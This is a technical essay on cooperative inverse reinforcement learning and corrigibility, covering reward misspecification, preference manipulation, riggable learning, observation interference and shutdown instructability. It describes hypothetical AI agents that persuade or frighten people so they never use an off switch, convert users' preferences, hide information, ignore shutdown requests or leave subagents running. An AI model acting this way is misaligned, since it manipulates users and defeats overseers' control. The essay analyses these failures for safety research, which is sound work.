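- Her reward function is the negative of the true one, and her planner does the reverse of what the true planner would do with it.

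The first three are about as simple as any explanation can be. A program for any pair that fits her behaviour can be used to reproduce that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Each of the three adds only a few lines to that shortest program. The fourth adds two minus signs to the true explanation, so it is about as simple. In the last row of the first table, for example, an owner who wants a fifth of the projects and nearly always says the opposite of what she means behaves just like one who wants four fifths of them and rarely errs.

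These results assume a programming language in which basic operations such as changing a sign take little code. Simplicity would favour the true pair in a language invented so that the single character "0" stands for that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the first three. They give anchoring as one reason. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate planner would have to include many details like this. Simplicity counts against the true pair if the conjecture is true, and can't single it out even if the conjecture is false, because the first three pairs are still about as simple.

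To narrow down the explanations, we have to assume something about people that observation can't establish. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. For example, assuming that the owner is right more often than not eliminates the last row of the table, but not the other three. Preferring simpler explanations may help to choose among those that remain.

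Economists make such assumptions too. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a result that the reward function can be determined exactly if the observer knows of a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. This sets the zero point of the scale, as switching off does in the running example, but the observer still needs a model of how rewards lead to choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) extends the problem to an agent's beliefs about the world. It examines which actions the agent might take given all the sets of beliefs that fit its past behaviour, rather than choosing one set.

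CIRL avoids the impossibility result by fixing the planner in advance. An agent that assumes Boltzmann behaviour, for example, has made its normative assumption. This leaves the question of how much harm a slightly wrong assumption does.

### Which errors the inference tolerates

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors each standard human model can tolerate. It considers an algorithm with unlimited data that finds a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its human model were correct. An error is tolerable if this reward function has the same best policies as the true one. A stricter test requires the two reward functions to rank all policies in the same order.

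| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the best policies correct | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always optimal | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Boltzmann | Any, if in every state she is most likely to take the best actions and sometimes takes each of the others | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

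Maximum causal entropy is a related model in which the human maximises her reward plus a bonus for behaving unpredictably.

The second column favours the Boltzmann model. Suppose someone takes the best of three routes home 50% of the time, the worst 40% and the middle one 10%. No value of β fits these numbers with the routes' true values, so the algorithm learns the wrong values, but it still learns which route is best. However, it ranks the worst route above the middle one, which matters if roadworks close the best route. An agent deciding whether to defer also needs to know more than which option is best, because it has to weigh the loss from a bad project against the gain from a good one.

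The Boltzmann model fails when a person's most frequent choice is not her best one. If someone usually stays up too late and regrets it, an algorithm that uses this model infers that she prefers to stay up.

None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount rate or a wrong transition function, which describes what the human's actions lead to. In 2022, Skalse and Abate expected a small error in either to lead to similar policies, and left the question for later. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the yes-or-no test with a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if the two rank all policies the same way and can be as large as 1. They prove that however small the error in the discount rate or the transition function, the distance is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. At a distance of 0.5, the two reward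 functions have almost nothing in common.

Even a tiny error in the assumed discount factor can matter a lot. Suppose a reward function gives 900 for entering a certain room and −1,000 for leaving it one step later. To someone with a discount factor of 0.9, a visit is worth 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so this pair of rewards has no effect on her behaviour. An algorithm that assumes a factor of 0.9 therefore can't determine from her behaviour whether her reward function contains the pair. If her factor is really 0.89, the visit is worth 900 − 890 = +10, which could outweigh everything she cares about. Both rewards can be scaled up without limit, so a smaller error in the discount factor gives no protection.

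Errors in the transition function work the same way. A bet that pays 1,000 on heads and costs 1,000 on tails has an expected value of 0 if the coin is fair, but 20 if heads comes up 51% of the time.

The algorithm in these examples has no evidence against the strange payments, but it doesn't have to learn them. A CIRL agent has a prior, and a prior that favours small or simple rewards would make these payments unlikely. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but the restricted set must still contain the true reward function, so designers again face the problem of wrong priors.

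The 2024 paper also proves that for a wide class of human models, including the Boltzmann model, even a tiny difference between the assumed and the actual behaviour can lead to a very wrong reward function. One reason is that a person who barely cares acts almost at random. If β is 1 and she prefers one option by 0.01, she chooses it 50.25% of the time. If she has the opposite preference, she chooses it 49.75% of the time, and an algorithm could easily confuse the two. I think this case is less alarming than it sounds, because the distance between reward functions doesn't reflect how strongly she cares, and someone who barely cares loses little if the agent gets her preference backwards. The result for discount rates is harder to dismiss, because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

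Another common assumption is that a person's policy stays the same while the algorithm observes her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work relies on this assumption even when it learns people's errors from data. Someone still finding out which dishes she likes will order some she turns out to dislike. An algorithm that treats all her orders as coming from one settled policy will misread the early ones.

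### Literal and pedagogic humans

In an assistance game, the human may also change her behaviour to teach the agent watching her, since she can gain by doing so. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask whether the agent should assume that she does. A literal human pursues her objective without trying to teach, and a literal robot interprets her actions on that assumption. A pedagogic human chooses her actions to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot expects her to do so.

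In their example, a robot watches someone walk and has to infer whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is forbidden and then sees her take the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the human is literal, raises that probability to 1 / (1 + 1/2) = 2/3. A pedagogic robot, which assumes she is pedagogic, raises it to 1.

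A literal robot paired with a pedagogic human draws a conclusion that is right but too weak. A pedagogic robot paired with a literal human becomes certain that grass is forbidden, although the human might have taken the pavement by chance. The second error is more dangerous here, because a robot that is certain has no reason to ask.

Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds, in terms of the payoff, for every game in which both players receive the same payoff. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the pedagogic ones, and U(H, R) the payoff of a pair. Then

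U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁).

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot R₁ is the best response to the pedagogic human H₁. The second holds because H₁ does at least as well with the literal robot R₀ as the literal human H₀ does, and the third because R₀ is the best response to H₀. The human need not be rational for these inequalities to hold, as long as her attempt at teaching doesn't make things worse. A literal robot with a pedagogic human is therefore never worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. If the robot knows that the human is pedagogic, a pedagogic robot is still the better choice in theory.

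The test used data from an earlier experiment with 60 people recruited online. Each participant moved through a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, which gives eight possible reward functions. In the literal condition, participants earned points only for their own moves. In the pedagogic condition, they were also told that another person would learn from their route and that they would receive that learner's points as a bonus. These participants tended to visit several safe colours and to loop over safe tiles. The robots then had to identify the correct reward function.

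As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot when people were trying to teach, though this difference was not statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot with simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so its weaker result with real teachers came from how they differ from the model.

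Part of the explanation is that some people in the pedagogic condition didn't teach. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of them better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot was still more accurate, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways nobody has identified.

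A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted the teachers' moves much better than either model alone, but a pedagogic robot that used the mixture was no more accurate. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example of nine observations of three kinds of behaviour, produced by two possible objectives. Only one kind of behaviour is ambiguous, and it occurs once under the first objective and twice under the second. One model makes the nine observations four times as probable as the other model does, but it treats the ambiguous behaviour as equally likely under both objectives, so it assigns the three correct answers a joint probability of (1/2)³ = 0.125. The other model overstates how often the second objective produces this behaviour, but assigns the correct answers a higher joint probability, (1/3)(2/3)² = 0.148. (The paper prints a different exponent, which appears to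 be a slip.) Designers who choose the human model that best predicts behaviour may therefore choose one that is worse at inferring preferences.

The experiment is limited evidence about assistance games. Participants thought they were teaching a person, and they could not adjust their teaching because they never saw what the learner did.

### The ceiling on what a literal robot can infer

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that literal robots have a serious fault of their own. In their block-building task, a literal robot that gives the human's goal a prior probability b can raise it to at most 2b / (1 + b) after her decisive move. This is a special case of a more general limit. Suppose a solitary expert has k equally good moves under the true goal, and those moves are also among the m equally good moves under the only other goal. In the limit of a perfectly rational expert, she takes any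 one of the shared moves with probability 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the other. By Bayes' rule, the robot's new belief in the true goal is

(b/k) / (b/k + (1 − b)/m) = mb / (mb + k(1 − b)).

In the task, k is 1 and m is 2. The robot builds the right shape only if its new belief exceeds 1/2, so no move helps the human when b is below 1/3. Assuming a more rational human doesn't help, because the formula already assumes perfect rationality. If k equals m, the robot learns nothing.

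The grass example has the same structure. With b = 1/2, the formula gives the 2/3 that the literal robot assigned to forbidden grass. Milli and Dragan see this weak inference as a safe error, whereas Lazarski and Fernández Fisac see it as the reason a human can't get what she wants.

### How one round of best responses removes the ceiling

The Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response procedure begins with the literal robot but assumes it sometimes picks the worse option. In the task, the human places one block and the robot places the last one. One shape needs both blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block is worth 1 and an incorrect one −1. Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.25 and responds with a Boltzmann β of 1.

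After a side block, this robot is unsure which shape she wants and adds a second side block 40% of the time. After a top block, it knows she wants the mixed shape and wrongly adds a second top block only 12% of the time. A human who anticipates these responses values her moves as follows.

| Shape she wants | Value of a side block | Value of a top block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided | 0.80 | −0.24 |
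| Mixed | 1.20 | 1.76 |

A builder working alone who wants the mixed shape has no reason to prefer either move. With a fallible robot, she prefers the top block because it identifies the mixed shape unambiguously. A side block then signals the two-sided shape, and a final, pragmatic robot that expects this kind of human can interpret a side block correctly from any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

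The signal depends on the assumption that the literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it never did, it would complete the mixed shape after either move, and the human would be indifferent again. The procedure also needs a fairly careful human. With the values in the table, a side block raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the two-sided shape from 25% to 40% if her β is 1, 55% if it is 2, and 86% if it is 5.

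Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the procedure is optimal for games in which each goal has its own signal and the human loses nothing by signalling. They call these games action-separable, and the procedure checks both conditions before it returns a solution. The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions available to each player.

The first condition is demanding because the human needs at least as many actions as there are goals. No single move could distinguish the 10^400 house plans in the Minecraft experiments. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work games in which one action fits several goals and the robot needs several steps to tell the goals apart.

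The experiments calculate both robots' beliefs in the block-building task for a range of priors and levels of rationality. They confirm that the literal robot stays below the ceiling while the pragmatic robot approaches certainty. No people took part, so the experiments don't show whether real users would discover the signals.

### Which robot should designers choose?

In the block-building task with b = 0.25 and a human who makes no slips, the literal robot always ends up building the mixed shape. It is therefore wrong in the 25% of games where she wants the other shape, whether or not she teaches. The pragmatic robot is never wrong if she teaches. If she acts as though alone and wants the mixed shape, she places a side block half the time and the robot misreads it, so it is wrong in 0.75 × 0.5 = 37.5% of games. The pragmatic robot therefore makes fewer mistakes on average if more than a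 third of users teach. That threshold rises to 78% at b = 0.1 and 98% at b = 0.01.

Milli and Dragan's advice is therefore sound when unusual goals are rare and many users don't teach. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac care less about the average. They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even when its model of them is inaccurate. If a pragmatic robot makes the wrong shape, the user can place a different block next time, but no block will get the rare shape from a literal robot. This argument is strongest when someone uses the robot repeatedly and can learn to handle it, and weaker when the first mistake does serious harm.

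This is also what they mean by "corrigible", a term they don't define formally. For them, a robot is corrigible if, whatever it believes at the start, the human has some action that leads it to her goal. This sense is much narrower than the definition by Soares and colleagues, which covers shutdown, manipulation and the repair of safety measures. A robot could be corrigible in the narrower sense and still resist being switched off.

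The claim that a literal robot leaves the human helpless also depends on which actions the analysis includes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac consider only side and top blocks, but mention that the human could place a block far away from the others. A robot would typically then lose confidence in its model and stop, which would prevent the wrong shape, though she still would not get the one she wanted. If the pragmatic robot assumes a highly rational human, it becomes nearly certain of her goal after a single block. If her hand slipped, the robot is nearly certain of the wrong goal and places the last block before she can correct it.

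## When the agent can influence preferences or what the human sees

The CIRL diagram assumes that the agent cannot change what the human wants. In reality, advertisers, friends and recommender systems all help to change people's preferences. The formal definition of CIRL also lets the human see the full state of the world, so the agent cannot hide any of it from her. Both assumptions remove arrows from the diagram, and adding them back creates new incentives.

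### An arrow into Θ

We can replace the single node Θ with one node per step, Θ_1, Θ_2, Θ_3 and so on. Each Θ_i has arrows to that step's reward R_i, to the human's action A_i^H and to Θ_{i+1}. We also add an arrow from each agent action A_i to Θ_{i+1}. The path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2 now runs from a decision through the human's preferences to a reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on them. Everitt and colleagues drew a similar path for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent that can reach the computer storing its reward function. There the path represents the agent rewriting its own rewards.

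In the running example, suppose the assistant believes with probability p = 0.8 that the project is good, meaning that the owner wants it, and she never errs. Leaving the decision to her is worth 8 on average. Now suppose the assistant can first persuade her to want any project, without losing any reward. If it does this and then asks her, she says "go" and it gets 10. The average gain from persuasion is 10(1 − p), which is 2 here and would be 5 if p were 0.5, so the assistant gains most when she is most likely to object. Her off switch still works, but she no longer wants to use it. The off-switch theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the assistant can't change the project's value to her.

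We could try to remove the agent's incentive to influence the human's preferences by making every reward depend on Θ_1, her preferences at the start. That deletes the path A_1 → Θ_2 → R_2 but leaves a longer one through her action, A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2^H → S_3 → R_3. If she changed her mind, she would stop working towards the old goal, so the agent may gain by preventing her from changing her mind.

### Preferences, reports and inferences

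An agent can also change what the human says without changing what she wants, or change its own conclusions about her. To compare three kinds of influence, suppose the owner errs one time in ten, so that asking her honestly is worth 6.8 at p = 0.8.

- The assistant changes her preferences. She now wants the project, which is worth 10 by her new standard.
- The assistant changes her report. It frightens her into saying "go" whatever she wants, and the project goes ahead. Θ is unchanged, so this is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A CIRL agent with an accurate human model would rather ask honestly, but an agent that earned its reward from her approval would frighten her.
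- The assistant changes its own inference. It predicts that she will say "go" if frightened, but its learning rule treats that "go" as an honest answer. It therefore expects to end up 97% sure that the project is good and values frightening her at 9.2. The true value is still 4.

An exact Bayesian would not make the last mistake, because it uses the same model to predict her answer and to interpret it. An agent can make this mistake if its rule for learning rewards is separate from its model of the world.

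### Whose preferences should count?

If the agent can change preferences, someone has to decide which preferences it should satisfy. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this choice in a model where θ can change at every step and the agent's actions affect how it changes. They assume that the agent knows every possible θ and how each one arises, so the difficulties they find do not come from uncertainty.

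In the paper's main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob normally rates being shown them at −100 and being left alone at +10. Showing them converts him, and he then rates being shown more at +100 and being left alone at −100. One step of being left alone returns him to normal. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 = 0 and leaving him alone yields 20. Over three steps, converting him yields 100 and leaving him alone yields 30, so the AI converts him.

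Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table's third column applies each to Bob over three steps, starting from his ordinary state.

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Best action with Bob | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at that step | Convert him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those he ends up with | Convert him | Ignores his earlier objections, and converts him even in a one-step game |
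| Initial reward | Those he starts with | Leave him alone | Locks in early preferences and can make his later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Leave him alone | Gives up on improving on his natural development, and can still influence him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Present ones, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Leave him alone | May allow little except inaction |
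| Myopic reward | Present ones, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Can still reward influence that works at once, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has declared correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still change him |
| ParetoUD | All of them | Leave him alone | May allow only inaction |

ParetoUD, one of the paper's own proposals, allows only policies that score at least as high as doing nothing under every possible θ. From these, it selects one that no other policy improves on under some θ without scoring lower under another.

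Initial reward suits CIRL in that it fixes Θ by definition, but an AI with this objective keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts out as one, and converts him back if he recovers. Such an AI can also change people in ways they will regret. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him writing, though by then he gives every step a reward of −10.

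Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because they count each click as it happens. The usual training of chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after it has affected them.

Changing how far ahead the AI plans does not solve the problem. A short horizon rules out influence that works slowly or raises reward only later, as with Bob. But clickbait raises reward immediately and reduces trust later, so an AI that looks one step ahead uses it, while one that looks further may not. Carroll and colleagues also study a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the average reward per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, an AI that maximises real-time reward will cause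 the change whenever its horizon is long enough.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any general formula can settle the matter. In one example, Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She resents the nudge, but once she has energy she is glad of it and wants more. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and disapprove of converting Bob. One could reply that the numbers leave out something relevant, such as what Diana and Bob each think about having their preferences changed. Carroll and colleagues accept that such preferences can't be represented directly in their model, but they doubt that designers could elicit everything relevant in practice.

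### Can we keep Θ fixed by redescribing it?

A defender of CIRL might put the changeable part of the human into the state S and keep a fixed Θ that specifies how much she values each outcome in each state of mind. The arrow from the agent's action then goes to S, which CIRL already allows. Carroll and colleagues reply that someone still has to choose how the fixed function scores a conversion that Bob opposes beforehand and welcomes afterwards. If the function uses his rating at the time, it is the same as real-time reward.

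Stuart Armstrong's post *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* works through a version of this move. The robot's first action can be manipulative, such as drugging the human or feeding her effective propaganda. If the robot takes that action, she then pursues the reward function θ′. Otherwise she pursues θ. The robot can predict this but doesn't know which reward function is hers.

The robot could treat the human's behaviour after the manipulation as irrational. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no one can tell from behaviour alone which part of it is irrational, and a robot that could already recognise all its manipulative actions would not have the problem. Or the robot could credit her with the single compound preference "θ′ if you manipulate me, θ if you don't". It would then count as merely learning a fixed fact about her.

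Armstrong objects that she has no such compound preference. In practice, the robot also still chooses which reward function she will pursue, and it will favour the one that is easier to satisfy. Which one looks easier depends on the prior, because multiplying all the rewards in θ′ by ten leaves her behaviour unchanged but makes manipulation look ten times as valuable. Designers could try to scale the two halves so that neither is more attractive, but the robot would first have to recognise that the preference is a compound. Favouring simpler models may not help it do so, because modelling a person forcibly injected with heroin as maximising opioid stimulation is much simpler than modelling her accurately.

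A commenter on the post suggests that CIRL may be unable to represent manipulation. Both players see the state, so the state cannot include what is in the human's mind. The model would need a hidden human state that the robot's actions can change. Another commenter considers these failings minor, because we can't expect an AI to work out what a person wants if she can't work it out herself. That seems fair in general, but less so if the AI caused her confusion.

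### Learning processes that an agent can rig

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when an agent can steer what it learns. They define a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions R given the agent's whole history h of actions and observations, and then define two properties.

A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the agent's history serves only as evidence about μ:

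P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible environments. A process is unriggable if the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, averaged over what may happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. Otherwise the process is riggable.

In their example, a child will adopt the career recommended by the first parent it asks. Being a banker is worth 10 to a child who wants to be one, and being a doctor is worth 1 to a child who wants to be one. The same rule can fall into any of three classes, depending on what the parents would say.

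- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either career, independently of the other, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whomever the child asks. But it is influenceable. When the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career.
- If the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor" and the child knows this, the process is riggable. The child picks its career by picking a parent.

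Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process has the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same optimal behaviour. This matching process may require a larger set of possible environments and some odd reward functions. For example, if the child's parents answer independently and both would say "banker", the matching process gives 3/2 of the banker's reward minus 1/2 of the doctor's.

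Unriggable processes can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can change its goal to wanting the other side to win. The process is unriggable because the chance of wanting white to win is one half either way. The agent makes the change because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. By the partial converse, some uninfluenceable process would produce the same behaviour, so being uninfluenceable does not guarantee that the agent learns the intended goal.

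A riggable process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. Suppose that, in the riggable case, asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1. The child still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father. Yet asking the father would be better for either career, banker or doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never acts against all its possible goals under an unriggable process, but that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions makes the agent do so.

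A Bayesian CIRL agent with a fixed Θ learns in an uninfluenceable way, since Θ is a fact about the environment. This guarantee holds within the agent's model and does not extend to a human whose preferences respond to what the agent does.

### Optimising what she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour can write a reward of its own and put it in the envelope. If it must instead maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope gains it nothing.

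Everitt and colleagues call an agent of this kind a counterfactual reward-function agent. Its designers specify a safe policy, π_safe, that should affect the human as little as possible. The agent then optimises the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed π_safe.

The diagram is a twin network, with two copies of most of the nodes. In one copy the agent's real actions produce the real states, and in the other π_safe chooses the actions. Each reward takes its state from the real copy and its reward function from the counterfactual copy. No path leads from a real action to the counterfactual reward function, so the agent cannot increase its reward by changing that function. What people really tell the agent affects reward only through the agent's later actions. Under assumptions like those for direct learning, the agent's only possible reason to influence what they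 tell it is therefore to learn more about what they would have said. In the running example, persuading the owner would gain the agent nothing, because a project she would have rejected without persuasion still counts as −20.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea on a small grid. The agent starts between a pile of money, which suits a banker, and a stethoscope, which suits a doctor. It can first ask a parent which career is right. The father is close and the mother is further away. Each move subtracts 0.1 from the agent's reward. The safe policy is to go straight to the mother, so the counterfactual agent treats her answer as correct. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears. Before asking, it gives each career a one-half chance of being right, so it values the money at 5 and the stethoscope at 0.5. The true rewards below are also calculated from the mother's answer.

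| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father because he is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Same answer, either career equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

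In the second row, the standard agent knows what it would hear and stays away to avoid hearing it. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by design, because the safe policy also determines which answer counts as correct. The scores would have been different if the designer had chosen a safe policy that goes to the father.

Unlike in CIRL, the designer of a counterfactual agent doesn't have to specify how human behaviour depends on Θ. The agent can instead learn from data how people's feedback depends on what they experience, as long as this dependence is the same in the real and counterfactual worlds. However, the agent may ignore a real correction that people would not have made under π_safe. Suppose an assistant books its owner on an overnight flight and she tells it never to do so again. She would not have said this under a safe policy that books nothing, so the assistant may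 disregard it. The approach can also require a lot of computation, and the agent may still press people for information.

If π_safe is to do nothing, the objective is also close to the natural shifts reward of Carroll and colleagues, so optimizing it can make Derek a miserable poet. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore have to get much of the process right in advance, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the agent correctable.

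### When the assistant controls what she sees

An agent can steer the human without changing her preferences by choosing what she sees. To represent this, we add a node for her observation at each step, with arrows into it from the state and the agent's action, and an information link from it to her next action. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether, in games of this kind, where each player may see only part of the state, an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide things from her.

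An action interferes with the human's observations if another action would have the same effect on the state and the immediate reward but show her strictly more. "Strictly more" means that someone could produce the poorer observation from the fuller one, for instance by deleting lines or adding noise, but not the reverse.

Sometimes the assistant does best by revealing bad news. Suppose it installs software on a machine where error logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The human can then run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only if the installation worked, for an average of 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human feedback, which can reward an assistant for hiding errors. They prove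 that if the assistant has no private information, some optimal pair of policies involves no interference with what the human sees.

Private information changes this, as it did in the off-switch game. Suppose the human asks for a list of the available versions of a software package, and only the assistant knows which are compatible with the rest of her system. The assistant can remove versions from the list but cannot send her a message. Five versions are available, and two are compatible. If she sees all five and picks at random, she succeeds 40% of the time. If the assistant hides the three incompatible versions, she always succeeds. In every optimal pair of policies, the assistant hides something, even though the human makes no mistakes.

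This seems to conflict with the rule that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the assistant's whole policy. If the human knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could not learn from the full list. They prove that an optimal pair never needs a policy that is less informative in this sense. A human who knows the policy can also form accurate probabilities about the world, so they call this interference, not deception. But she can pick the right version without knowing the policy, and if she then assumes the list is complete, she will wrongly believe that the missing versions are unavailable.

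An assistant may also interfere with what the human sees to find out what she wants. In another example, a human chooses between two computers. She cares a lot whether a machine is built around graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about who made the processor. Both machines have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only the weaker preference. The assistant will later have to choose between the two types for her, so it makes one of the machines look like a graphics machine and watches what she picks. It has this incentive because she picks whatever looks best at the time, without trying to inform it. She could instead tell it her preference through a code, such as picking the first machine if she prefers graphics chips, but people are unlikely to settle on one.

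Human error gives the assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a person must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A long manual page shows which setting is better and by how much. A short summary shows only which is better, so after reading it she values that setting at 4. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she picks correctly 98% of the time after reading the summary, for an average value of 3.93. After reading the manual, she picks correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and 99.9% of the time when it is 7, for an average value of 3.86, so the assistant shows her the summary.

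Emmons and colleagues explain this by saying that a long page is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include page length. The summary does better because the Boltzmann model assumes people are careless when little is at stake, and she can't tell from the summary that little is at stake. The calculation doesn't show how often real people would behave this way.

| Reason to interfere | Human | Assistant's private information | What removes the reason |
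|---|---|---|---|
| To pass on what it knows | Plays optimally | Needed | A free channel to the human |
| To learn what she wants | Takes the best immediate option | Not needed | Free channels both ways, or a human who plays optimally |
| To reduce her errors | Errs as in the Boltzmann model | Not needed | A human who doesn't err |

Only the last reason requires an irrational human. The free channels in the table are idealised, because messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them.

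Emmons and colleagues simulated a case that combines the first and last reasons. A human chooses one of five products. Each product's value is the sum of two qualities, both drawn at random between 0 and 1. She sees only the first quality and chooses according to the Boltzmann model. The assistant sees the second quality of some products and can hide products from her. The experiment ran 30,000 trials for each setting.

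When the assistant saw two of the hidden qualities and the human chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four products, which amounts to choosing for her. A random choice is worth 1 on average, and the assistant's best guess is worth about 1.21. A human who reliably picks the product that looks best to her gets about 1.33 without help, so hiding four products from her would do harm. The best number of products to hide fell as the human became more reliable. When the assistant saw none of the hidden qualities, each product it hid lowered the reward, and hiding helped more as it saw more of them.

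No people took part, and the simulated human never wondered why products were missing. Someone who found out about the filtering might trust the assistant less or resent the loss of choice, but the payoff includes neither reaction. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could disclose when they are interfering and let users override the interference. This would also help users tell helpful filtering from harmful filtering, since a shortened list looks the same to them whatever the assistant's reason.

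## Testing CIRL against formal definitions of corrigibility

An agent can leave the human's off switch working and still influence her so that she never uses it. A test of corrigibility therefore has to cover both what the agent does before she decides and whether it obeys her afterwards. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) use causal influence diagrams to give definitions that cover both, and apply them to CIRL.

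### The shutdown problem

Their diagram, which they call a shutdown problem, contains the path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U.

The agent makes a first decision, D₁. The human then asks it to shut down (H = 0) or doesn't (H = 1), and the agent makes a second decision, D₂. S is 0 if the agent and any subagents it has created have shut down, and U is the human's utility. Her preferences, Θ, affect both her request and U.

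In the off-switch game, the agent can only act, wait or switch itself off. Here D₁ and D₂ can be any decisions, so D₁ might be a lie or a threat. Because S is a separate node, the model also covers an agent that decides to shut down but can't, for instance because it handed its work to subagents that keep running. The human is a chance node with any probabilities, so she need not be rational or follow the Boltzmann model. A policy is beneficial if it gives her an expected utility of at least 0, the utility of a neutral outcome.

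The running example in *Human Control* is a very capable chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can manipulate a user at D₁, and at D₂ it can ignore her request, perhaps by opening a new chat window. Suppose that talking to it is worth +1 to half of its users and −1 to the other half, and that shutting down is worth 0. Left alone, users ask it to shut down exactly when talking is worth −1. If it manipulates them, they ask for the opposite of what they want. Compare two policies:

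- Respect and obey: leave the user alone, then do what she asks.
- Manipulate and invert: manipulate her, then do the opposite of what she asks.

Both policies shut down for exactly the users who would rather not talk, so both are worth 1/2 on average.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it meets three requirements.

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. The agent always shuts down on request. The "do" means that we set the request from outside, so obedience also covers requests that this human would never make.
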